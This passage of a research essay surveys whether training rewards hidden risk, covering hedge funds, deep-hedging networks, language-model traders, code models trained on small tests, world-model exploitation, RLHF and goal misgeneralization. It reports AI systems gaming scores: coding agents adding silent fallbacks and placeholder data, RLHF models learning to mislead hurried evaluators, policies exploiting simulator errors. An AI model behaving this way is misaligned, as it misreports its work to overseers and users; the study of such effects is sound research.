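A third group of researchers doubts that exposure explains the high returns. Gao, Gao and Song (2012), in *Do Hedge Funds Exploit Rare Disaster Concerns?*, built an index of the price of insurance against extreme market falls, using puts that pay only after a large drop. When investors are frightened, this price jumps, often by far more than later losses justify. A manager who can tell when to sell this insurance, and to whom, could collect the excess without bearing more disaster risk than other managers.

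Gao and colleagues ranked funds by how closely their returns followed the index. The top tenth earned 0.96 percent a month more than the bottom tenth, although it was less exposed to disaster risk on a wide range of measures. Its lead was even larger in bad times, including 2008. They also tested whether these funds had bought insurance and profited when its price rose. Funds that pay for insurance in advance should lose money in the month before the index rises, but funds with that pattern did no better than others.

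If this reading is right, some of the best records come from ability, and ranking by returns does not always favour exposure. But the other finding still stands, because the return gap that Agarwal and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for funds' sensitivity to disaster fears. Some managers probably earn a premium for exposure, while others earn money by judging fear well. Returns alone cannot separate the two groups with certainty, and nobody can rerun a hedge fund's history with its exposure removed.

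### A network trained to hedge

A similar experiment is possible with a trading program. A bank that has sold a call option must pay the buyer if the market index ends above an agreed level. It can protect itself by holding some of the index and adjusting the amount every day. In the standard method, delta hedging, the amount depends on how much the option's price changes when the index moves. Deep hedging trains a neural network to choose the amount instead.

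Horikawa and Nakagawa argued in 2024 that in an idealized market, such a network adds a speculative bet to the standard hedge. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested this in a more realistic simulated market, fitted to five years of the S&P 500. The index started at 100, and the option ran for 63 trading days and cost 3.16. They trained each network on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on 100,000 new ones. They then subtracted the standard hedge from the network's position each day. Both positions hedge the same option, so the remainder is only what the network did differently.

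The training score depended on the hedging error ξ, which is what the bank owes at the end minus the value of its hedge. A positive error is a loss. The score was expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk,

CVaR(α) = E[ξ | ξ ≥ the α-quantile of ξ]

or the average error in the worst 1 − α of outcomes. With α at 95 percent, only the worst 5 percent of outcomes count. With α at 1 percent, everything except the best 1 percent counts, so the score is close to a plain average and a gain can make up for a loss.

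| Outcomes counted in the score | Average profit of the remainder | Risk of the remainder, by the same measure | Rank correlation of the network's positions with the standard hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | 1.372 | −1.306 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | 1.371 | −0.807 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | 1.370 | 0.071 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.94 |
| Worst 10% | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.96 |
| Worst 5% | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.97 |

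When the score gave bad outcomes little extra weight, the remainder earned about 1.37 on average, or 43 percent of the option's price, and had a very fat tail of losses. The network had more or less stopped hedging. In the first two rows, its bet had negative risk, meaning it scored as safer than doing nothing. When the score counted only the worst 15 percent of outcomes or fewer, the network stopped speculating, stayed close to the standard hedge and improved on it slightly.

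The average profit hardly varied among the tolerant settings, probably because the network bought as much of the index as its borrowing limit allowed, about one share. This made money on average because the simulated index tended to rise. The network's excess holding would then be one share minus the hedge for a call. When the index rises, the share and the hedge roughly cancel, which limits the gain, but when it falls, the hedge shrinks towards zero and the share loses money point for point. Selling a put has the same pattern of gains and losses. A rough calculation with bell-curve returns gives an average profit of about 1.5 for such a put, not far from 1.37. If this is right, the network was trained to hedge but learned a strategy like LJM's.

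François and colleagues changed only how much of the distribution the score counted, and the exposure appeared or vanished with that change. This is good evidence of selection for exposure in Sober's sense, rather than of exposure that merely accompanied some other ability.

The network had trained on plenty of heavy losses, since the worst 1 percent of the training paths alone comprised 4,000 paths. The score counted those losses, but a higher average outweighed them. The profit also held up on 100,000 new paths, unlike the apparent arbitrage that an optimizer finds in a short sample. The result is therefore not evidence of a drift caused by a small sample, and more data would not have discouraged the bet. In the model of 1,000 strategies, by contrast, strategies with hidden risk win because their records contain no crash, a situation that François and colleagues did not create.

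### Training with few extreme losses

The same group found no speculation in a follow-up study, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks to hedge a straddle with the index and another option, in a simulator that reproduced the behaviour of the S&P 500 and its options from 1996 to 2020. After the researchers subtracted a standard hedge, the remainder had positive risk in every test, and its profits centred on zero or below. The networks also did not choose their option positions to collect the premium, as the correlation between the two was practically zero.

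This agrees with the earlier result, because every score in the 2025 study discouraged speculation. One counted the worst 5 percent of outcomes, another counted only losses, and the third treated unexpected gains as errors too. The researchers also penalized any strategy whose shortfall might exceed the hedge's starting value before the option expired, because a trained hedger can slip into doubling. This strategy raises the stake after each loss to win the money back, and it usually earns a little but occasionally loses a great deal. Without the penalty, the networks scored on the worst 5 percent were more prone to large shortfalls before expiry, so even a cautious score did not fully control the risk. The study did not repeat the tolerant settings that had produced speculation.

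Another weakness of a score that counts only very rare losses is that it rests on very few observations. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, point out that this makes the usual estimate of such losses unstable, and that the worst outcomes may not appear in the data. They replaced the average of the worst observed losses with an estimate from extreme value theory, based on a curve fitted to a larger group of bad outcomes. Their method recalculated the risk separately for every adjustable parameter, which is impractical for a large network.

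In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed that obstacle and compared the two estimates in a market with rare jumps. The network hedged a sold call that pays only if a share rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. Jumps occurred on about 2.5 percent of paths and typically raised the price by half. Both versions of the network were trained to minimize the average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, and they differed only in how training estimated that average.

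In an ordinary test of 100,000 paths, the two networks performed almost identically. Both had an average error of −1.31, which is a small profit, and their largest losses were 50.09 and 48.80. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested both on 3,000 paths from the 0.1 percent of cases in which the option paid out most. The network trained with the usual estimate lost 17.49 on average and 114.27 at worst, while the one trained with the fitted curve lost 10.03 on average and 84.36 at worst.

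Two systems with matching ordinary results can therefore have very different exposures, and even a large ordinary test may not reveal the difference. Here, the difference more likely came from a noisy estimate of the tail than from selection for exposure, which makes it closer to brittleness. The training score ignored everything outside the worst 0.1 percent, so profits in calm markets could not have made the riskier network look better. The extra exposure may still have earned a small premium, even though the averages are equal. An additional loss of 7.46 in one case out of 1,000 costs about 0.007 per option, and a premium of that size could disappear when the averages are rounded to two decimals.

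If scarce data caused the exposure, more data should reduce it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained the networks on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, and saw no steady improvement on the extreme test in either version. The fitted curve did better than the networks at every size. More data may not have helped because networks usually train on small batches of paths, so each step includes few extreme cases regardless of the total. The range of sample sizes may also have been too narrow, since even the smallest sample contained about 50 paths from the worst 0.1 percent.

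### Language models as traders

Companies now also let language models trade, and benchmarks rank the models by their returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on three periods in the American stock market: the rally of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The models chose among 56 large companies once every five trading days. They saw each headline only after its publication time, and in many runs Wang hid names and dates to make it harder for them to rely on memory.

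Wang split each return into two parts, much as François and colleagues had split the network's positions. One part is what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to a few investment styles, such as growth stocks. The rest, called alpha, would reflect skill at picking stocks. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78 percent of the result. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and alpha averaged −2.3 percent a year. The models' purchases and sales did about as well as the same trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same industries.

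This exposure was mostly the ordinary kind, which gains and loses with the market every day. The main accounts could only buy shares and could not borrow or sell options, so a model could not sell crash insurance. The models also did not behave like insurance sellers in 2020. They sold shares too late and bought them back too slowly. On average, they had 69 percent of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14 percent at the low in March, and 42 percent at the end of June, after much of the recovery.

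Wang prompted general-purpose models to trade and did not train them on their returns, so the experiment itself did not select for exposure. Someone who picks a model from the ranking could still do so. Luck makes that choice unreliable, because changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 rally were only 8.7 points apart. Exposure also affects the ranking. The two models that moved least with the market in 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, finished last in that year's rally but first and third in the falling market of 2022.

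## Agents trained on tests, simulators and human approval

Outside finance, a premium rarely has a market price, but researchers sometimes know what the score leaves out. Tests of code may cover only small inputs, a learned simulator is unreliable where it had little data, and human evaluators overlook some kinds of error. If training favours weaknesses in these gaps, the weaknesses should become more common as training continues, and removing them should lower the score. Experiments on code come closest to showing this.

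### Programs that pass only small tests

In programming contests, a program must give the right answers and also stay within limits on time and memory. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, may manage this on small inputs but take far too long on large ones. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used this to build training rewards with a known gap. A program y earned

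R(y) = 1 if y passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise

They trained five models with k set to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a sixth with all the tests. All six started from the same network and trained on the same problems, so only the reward differed. The researchers then gave every model new problems and ran its programs on full sets of tests. For each program that failed, they recorded whether it first broke a limit, or first gave a wrong answer or crashed. The table shows results for models with 32 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

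| Tests used in training | Broke time or memory limit (hard problems) | Wrong answer or crash (hard problems) | Solved (all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% | 61.6% |

Checking only small inputs roughly doubled the share of programs that ran out of time or memory. It also reduced wrong answers, and the overall solve rate barely changed. An evaluator who looked only at the solve rate would have seen little difference between the two models.

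The trade-off also appeared when the models could run Python code as they worked, and when they had a whole terminal. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, showed it even on problems of medium difficulty. The trade-off seems to arise wherever problems are close to the limit of a model's ability.

The wrong answers suggest that slowness helped programs pass tests that did not check for it. If slowness had been a neutral flaw, training on large inputs should have removed it without causing many other failures. Instead, wrong answers and crashes on hard problems rose by 11.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the advantage slowness gave. Some slow programs also contain bugs that the time limit hides. Zheng and colleagues looked for these by rerunning the slow programs with 100 times as much time and asking a language model to judge those that still did not finish. Counting the buggy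 programs as wrong would lower the estimate only to about 10.5 points.

In one contest problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid, and the program must report where each one comes to rest. A model trained only on tests with inputs of up to 100 characters simulated the fall step by step and passed the full tests in all five attempts. The model trained on all the tests failed all five of its attempts. In the attempt the paper prints, it began with a faster method that uses a more complicated data structure.

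Training selected for simple methods, which are easier to get right and often slow. It did not select for slowness itself, since a fast, correct program would have earned the same reward. On hard problems, the correct programs that a model of limited skill can write tend to be slow. On easier problems, the model can write a program that is both fast and correct, so slowness earns no extra reward. LJM's case was different because buyers of puts paid the firm for taking on the risk itself.

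Another possible explanation is that models learn less from strict rewards because fewer programs receive any credit. If so, partial credit should help. Zheng and colleagues gave programs more credit for handling larger inputs. This made the reward smoother, but the resulting models showed the same trade-off between writing slow programs and writing wrong ones.

The differences grew with training, as we would expect if selection caused them. After 400 steps the six models failed in similar ways. By step 3,600 they had spread out in order of reward strictness, and by step 6,400 they were further apart. This comparison does not show how much of the gap arose because loose rewards favoured slow programs and how much because strict rewards selected against them.

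More tests do not help if nearly all of them use small inputs. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on an older collection of problems that has more tests but few large inputs. On hard problems, 28.9 percent of its programs exceeded the limits, compared with 15.8 percent after training on the newer collection. Similarly, in the model of 1,000 strategies, a longer record does not reduce exposure if it contains no crash.

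The researchers also changed the habit without further training. They took the difference between the weights of a strictly trained model and a loosely trained one, and used it to move the strict model's weights further from the loose model's. The altered model broke the limits less often but gave more wrong answers. On problems that both models solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. This experiment is less clean than Andersson's on widowbirds because it changed speed and correctness together.

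These failures are neither rare nor catastrophic. Even the models trained on all the tests exceeded the limits in nearly 9 percent of attempts at hard problems, and each failure ruined only that attempt. Anyone could find the weakness quickly by trying a few large inputs. The experiment is good evidence that a gap in the tests affects what a model learns, but it does not show how training affects failures that occur once in a million uses.

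### Code that hides its own failures

A habit of writing code that hides errors from its user would be more worrying. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to group a wiki's pages by topic. The agent usually writes the clustering method he wants, then adds a simpler one, such as alphabetical grouping, that runs if the first fails. The user may not notice which one is running. In his experience, agents also substitute placeholder data when they cannot get real data from another service. His best guess is that reinforcement learning taught them to do this, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training.

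This is plausible because many tests check only that a program returns something of the right form, and a program that substitutes a default value will pass more of those tests than one that stops with an error. But Goedecke offers personal experience and no measurements, and the habit could have other causes. Agents may have learned it from code that people wrote, or their developers may have asked for it in hidden instructions.

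Researchers could test the conjecture by taking programs that a model wrote during training, deleting the fallbacks and running the same tests again. If fewer programs passed, the fallbacks were raising the score. They could also train two copies of one model, one on ordinary tests and the other on tests that disable the main method and reward a clear error message. If training selects for fallbacks, they should become more common in the first copy and less common in the second. If fallbacks are just as common before reinforcement learning as after it, Goedecke's explanation is probably wrong.

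### Errors in a learned simulator

Some agents practise in a *world model*, a network trained on recorded experience to predict the result of each action. Such a model always contains errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the danger with a maze in which the model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. The shortcut reaches the goal in three steps, while a valid route takes seven. A policy trained in this model to reach the goal quickly will take the shortcut and, in the real maze, run into the wall.

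Training maximizes the predicted return, which is the true return plus the model's error, so the policy learns to favor actions whose return the model overestimates and to avoid those whose return it underestimates. Large errors are most likely in situations where the model had little data, so training tends to push the policy towards those situations. The simulation optimization bias of Muratore and colleagues has a similar cause, but here the policy can also steer towards an error step by step.

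A false shortcut in the world model is selected for in Sober's sense, because deleting it would lower the predicted return. Exploitation should therefore make predicted returns higher than real ones, whereas the predicted returns of a merely brittle policy could be too high or too low.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the opportunity for exploitation almost always exists. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

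J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that reality favours one and the model favours the other. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the policies can vary continuously, for instance in how often they choose each action. The model is then exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless all the policies do equally well in reality or in the model.

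The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises J and lowers Ĵ, the policies before and after it are the pair we are looking for. If no such change exists for any policy, J and Ĵ always rise in the same direction, and the paper shows that they must then rank all policies identically. The result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not help. It also covers two rewards in the same environment, which is roughly the situation with loose and strict tests of code.

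The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair, or that the disagreement is large enough to matter. A second result limits its size. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ (measured by total variation distance). Then reality and the model cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each, as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is no longer than

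H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For an error δ of 1 percent and a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 percent extends it to 101 steps. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

### Looking for exploitation in practice

Experiments have found less exploitation than the theorem might suggest. In 2019, several groups regarded exploitation as a major obstacle to learning inside world models. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across all the paper's tasks the predictions tended to be too low, whereas exploitation should make them too high.

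Their method was designed to prevent the problem. It started from situations the robot had actually encountered and used the model to predict only a short way ahead. Predictions 500 steps long were too inaccurate for the robot to learn from. The method also kept collecting real experience with the latest policy and retraining the model on it. If a policy had found a shortcut that worked only in the model, it would soon have tried it in reality, and the failure would have entered the training data. The result shows that a precaution worked, but it is little evidence of what happens without one.

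Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a similar finding for a planner that repeatedly adjusts its next actions to raise the predicted return. The gap between predicted and actual returns was small on a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, even though such a planner should be good at finding actions whose returns are overestimated. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead and replanned at every step, so it could correct its mistakes. Spieler and Behnke ran this check on one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

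They also test more directly whether the planner favors doubtful predictions. One version subtracts a penalty when the networks that predict future rewards disagree. If the planner were exploiting errors, removing the penalty should have made its performance much worse. On three of four tasks, the fully trained planner did only slightly worse without it, and on the fourth it did better. The penalty mattered more when the planner was used during training.

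On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, an existing planner overestimated future rewards early in training but underestimated them by the end, whereas steady exploitation should have kept the estimates too high. However, planning further ahead or adjusting the actions more times sometimes reduced performance. Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason, and optimizing harder against a flawed model could well have this effect.

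All these comparisons concern typical returns, so they are reasonable evidence against common exploitation in the systems tested, but not against rare exploitation.

Not every failure of a world model is exploitation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that did not recognize that a pedestrian was trapped underneath it and drove on. They give no reason to think overlooking trapped pedestrians had improved the car's score in training, and brittleness seems the simpler explanation.

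The researchers propose repairing the world model with human judgements. A person picks the more realistic of two imagined sequences, mostly from situations in which the model is uncertain. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rules of each maze made the comparisons instead. After 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The researchers did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired model still found shortcuts. They warn that the wording of the question matters, because someone who is asked which route is *better*, rather than more realistic, may choose the one through the wall.

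### Errors that evaluators miss

The same difficulty arises when human approval is the score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model to predict their ratings. Wen and colleagues studied its effect on evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge either programs a model had written or its answers to questions about long texts.

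After training, the model was better at convincing people that its work was correct, but the work was correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 50 answers out of 100 right, and evaluators accept all 50. Of its 50 wrong answers, 30 contain obvious errors, which evaluators catch 90 percent of the time, and 20 contain subtle errors, which they catch 40 percent of the time. They therefore accept 3 of the obvious errors and 12 of the subtle ones, a false positive rate of 30 percent. Now suppose training changes the mix to 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. Evaluators accept 1 of the obvious errors and 24 of the subtle ones, so the false positive rate rises to 50 percent. They now approve 75 answers instead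 of 65, although the model is no more accurate.

In this example, training selects for subtle errors because replacing an obvious error with a subtle one raises the expected score. The study fits this account fairly well. Since training did not improve accuracy, the model before training serves as a rough matched baseline. But training may also have made all the answers more fluent and confident, which would lead hurried people to accept more of them, right or wrong. The extra false positives would then arise because the answers were more persuasive in general, and the errors might be no harder to spot.

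The method Zheng and colleagues used for code could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train copies of one model on approval from evaluators with different amounts of time, then have careful experts examine all the answers. If training selects for errors that people miss, each copy's remaining errors should mostly be the kind its own evaluators had no time to catch. A general gain in persuasiveness would not produce that pattern.

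Like the slow programs, these errors are common, and some would be easy to find with more time. But they are closer to hidden risk, because the people who miss them also give the approval that determines what the model learns.

### Why a guess is worth making

A score can also encourage risk without overlooking any errors. If only success earns a reward, a wrong answer earns the same as an honest "I don't know", namely nothing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed this by adding a reward for giving up safely. Success earned 1, an error earned 0, and a safe fallback earned c, a number between 0 and 1. The fallback might be to admit ignorance, undo some changes or hand the task to another model. (This is an open admission of failure, unlike the silent fallbacks that Goedecke describes.)

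An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so it is worth making only if p > c. When c is zero, a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth taking, however much a failure would harm the user.

The clearest test used Minesweeper, a game in which the player must uncover the safe squares of a grid and loses by hitting a mine. Arora and colleagues trained separate copies of a small language model with different values of c, then tested them on 500 new boards with a limit of 12 turns. Reaching the limit without hitting a mine counted as a safe fallback.

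| Reward for a safe but unfinished game (c) | Finished the board | Hit a mine | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

The model that received no reward for a safe game hit a mine almost three times as often as the one trained with c at 0.5. Its errors also became much more frequent late in the game, when the incentive to gamble is strongest, because a player running out of turns gains nothing from a safe move that leaves the board unfinished.

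A simple explanation based on premiums does not account for the whole result. If the gambles had been winning games, giving them up should have lowered the model's completion rate, but with c at 0.5 the rate was ten points higher. Arora and colleagues suggest that the safety reward led the model to positions from which the board was easier to finish. The rules give a clear incentive to gamble, but the habit the model learned apparently did not improve its score.

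The model had hit plenty of mines during training, so the sample contained the failures, but hitting a mine scored no worse than leaving a game unfinished. More training games would not fix that, just as more price paths would not have stopped François and colleagues' hedging networks from speculating.

Arora and colleagues report a larger change on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where errors fell from 79.1 to 8.9 percent while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. The model withheld about 73 more answers per 100 problems, of which about three would have been right. This is weaker evidence about training, because both error rates come from one model under different instructions, and the higher rate came when it was told to always attempt an answer. A separate model, trained only on success and given neutral instructions, also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that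 it would guess.

Rewarding a fallback is harder than it sounds. With standard training methods, models often learned to fall back every time and stopped solving tasks altogether. In a simple maze game, this happened at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the agent almost never fell back. Once nearly every attempt ends the same way, training has few other outcomes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximized

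(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model always has a reason to keep trying.

By the same reasoning, these experiments are far from catastrophic risk. Suppose a success gains 1, a fallback gains nothing and an error loses L. An attempt is worthwhile only if p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L), so the appropriate value of c is L/(1 + L). The highest value that Arora and colleagues used with language models was 0.8, which suits an error whose loss is four times the gain from a success. For a loss a million times the gain, c would have to be about 0.999999, and the reward for a success would barely exceed the reward for a fallback.

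## The case that the drift is theorized more than observed

Training favoured slow programs in the code study and speculative bets in the hedging study, but both weaknesses were common and easy to find. Neither study showed a rare disaster becoming more likely because the risk behind it raised the score. A sceptic can add that trained systems already fail badly for reasons that don't depend on risk being rewarded, and that some learners drift away from risk.

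### Equal scores, unequal failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Infections at first grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Infections grow by about 10 percent a day both with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2. But about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and only about 1.5 percent in the second. Both forecasts fit the early data equally well, so which one the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

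Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not predict its score on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

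If a weakness raised the score, training should push every copy of the model towards it. D'Amour and colleagues use this reasoning to separate underspecification from what they call structural failures, in which a shortcut does improve accuracy. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate classifier for those pictures would use it. A weakness that varies from seed to seed looks more like an accident.

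Selection could play a larger role than that argument seems to allow. The copies differed from one another by a few points, but pixelation lowered their scores by 56 points on average. Underspecification explains the differences between copies but not the loss they share. Much of that loss must come from detail missing in the pixelated pictures, but some may come from shortcuts that help on sharp pictures.

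The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because the standard scores hardly varied. Suppose a weakness adds 0.05 points of accuracy, half the standard deviation between copies. A researcher would need to train about 63 networks with the weakness and 63 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Yet if half of a large pool of candidates had the weakness and a developer kept the top-scoring 1 percent, about 80 percent of those kept would have it.

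### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

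During training, an agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end earned exactly the same reward as one that sought the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run right because that was easier. But ease of learning can act like extra reward. An agent that picks up a habit sooner also raises its score sooner, so an optimizer that compares agents before they have finished learning will favour that habit.

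*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the training situations fit two goals equally well. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen even when the two goals fit slightly unequally. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average return can therefore produce such an agent whenever α ≤ ε.

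In one experiment, a simulated mouse earned a reward for finding cheese, which was usually in the top left corner of a maze. After ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner and missed cheese elsewhere unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels put the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, and about 1 percent in a third game.

This helps the sceptic more than CoinRun does. A mouse that ignored the cheese lost some reward during training but kept the habit, so the weakness survived even though training selected against it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could often prevent it by searching for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result and training on those. In the maze, this worked even when only 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. It was less reliable when the program had to estimate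 the best possible result, and in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent does not play Go well in general. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and KataGo responds to the threat to that ring too late to save it. Human experts can learn this strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

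Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, another trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. All three failed against newly trained attackers. The program trained for nine rounds beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 81 percent of games against it when it played at a superhuman setting. Training that attacker took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program.

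A different type of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo learns mainly from games against itself, and an opponent that plays the same way may never exploit such a ring. They also note that Go has no inherent trade-off between beating ordinary opponents and resisting hostile ones. A gap in experience is therefore a more likely explanation than a trade-off. A network of limited size might still benefit from a quick rule for judging whether stones are safe, if the rule works for nearly every shape in ordinary games, but these experiments do not measure that benefit.

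### When disasters drop out of experience

An agent can create a gap in its own experience by learning to avoid disasters. Many agents train on a store of recent events. Once an agent avoids disasters, few new ones enter the store and the old ones eventually leave it. The network may then forget why it avoided certain situations and return to them. Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They keep the situations that came shortly before past disasters in a separate store, and train a second network on them to estimate the danger F of any situation. The agent then learns the value of an action from

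reward + value of the best next action − λF

where λ sets how strongly the danger counts.

An agent that has forgotten a danger could wander back into it by chance, even if the dangerous route offers no advantage. But if that route is faster, a recent record without disasters makes it look better, and training will pull the agent back towards it.

More recent work shows that training can wear away a useful skill simply because the skill is rarely seen to succeed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck 20 percent of the time, and for some chests there is a 5 percent chance that the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures, the probability of a changed lock is

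0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57 percent

and switching to the hammer becomes the better bet.

The models first learned from recorded games and then from rewards. When the recorded games showed the switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it from rewards. Reward training instead cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The method compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and it can reinforce the hammer only if at least one attempt in the group uses it and wins. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain such a win.

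In these runs, more training made a weakness worse even though the weakness lowered the score, so an investigator who saw only the trend could easily mistake it for selection. Longer training would help distinguish the two. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, whereas a weakness that raised the score should keep spreading as long as no disaster occurs. The same result also shows a limit on selection for exposure, since a network that never tries a risky shortcut cannot earn a reward for it, however large.

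### Learners that become too cautious

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March named the *hot stove effect*, a bias that arises when learners avoid whatever has gone badly. Learners who overrate an option discover the mistake because they keep choosing it, but those who underrate it stop choosing it, so their mistake remains.

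Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias appears even if learners only sample an option less after bad results. Suppose an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, after the ten further trials. A first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3, because only one trial is added. Across all learners, the final average is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59 percent of learners end up below zero. The bias fades as samples grow, and it reverses if learners try an option more often after bad results.

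This mechanism pushes learners away from exposure, and *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, shows how strong the effect can be. It simulated 30 investors who could each withdraw 1 from a fund immediately or stay. Those who stayed received up to 2 with probability θ, and nothing if the fund defaulted. Withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, which reduced the payout for everyone who stayed. When θ was above about 0.77, staying paid more on average whatever the others did.

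The investors were simple programs that learned by trial and error. Each kept an estimate of what staying was worth, and whenever it stayed, it moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. They sometimes explored by choosing at random, but did so less often over time. They stayed at any θ above about 0.56 when the fund reliably paid the average amount, but when the fund could default, they withdrew far too often, even above 0.77.

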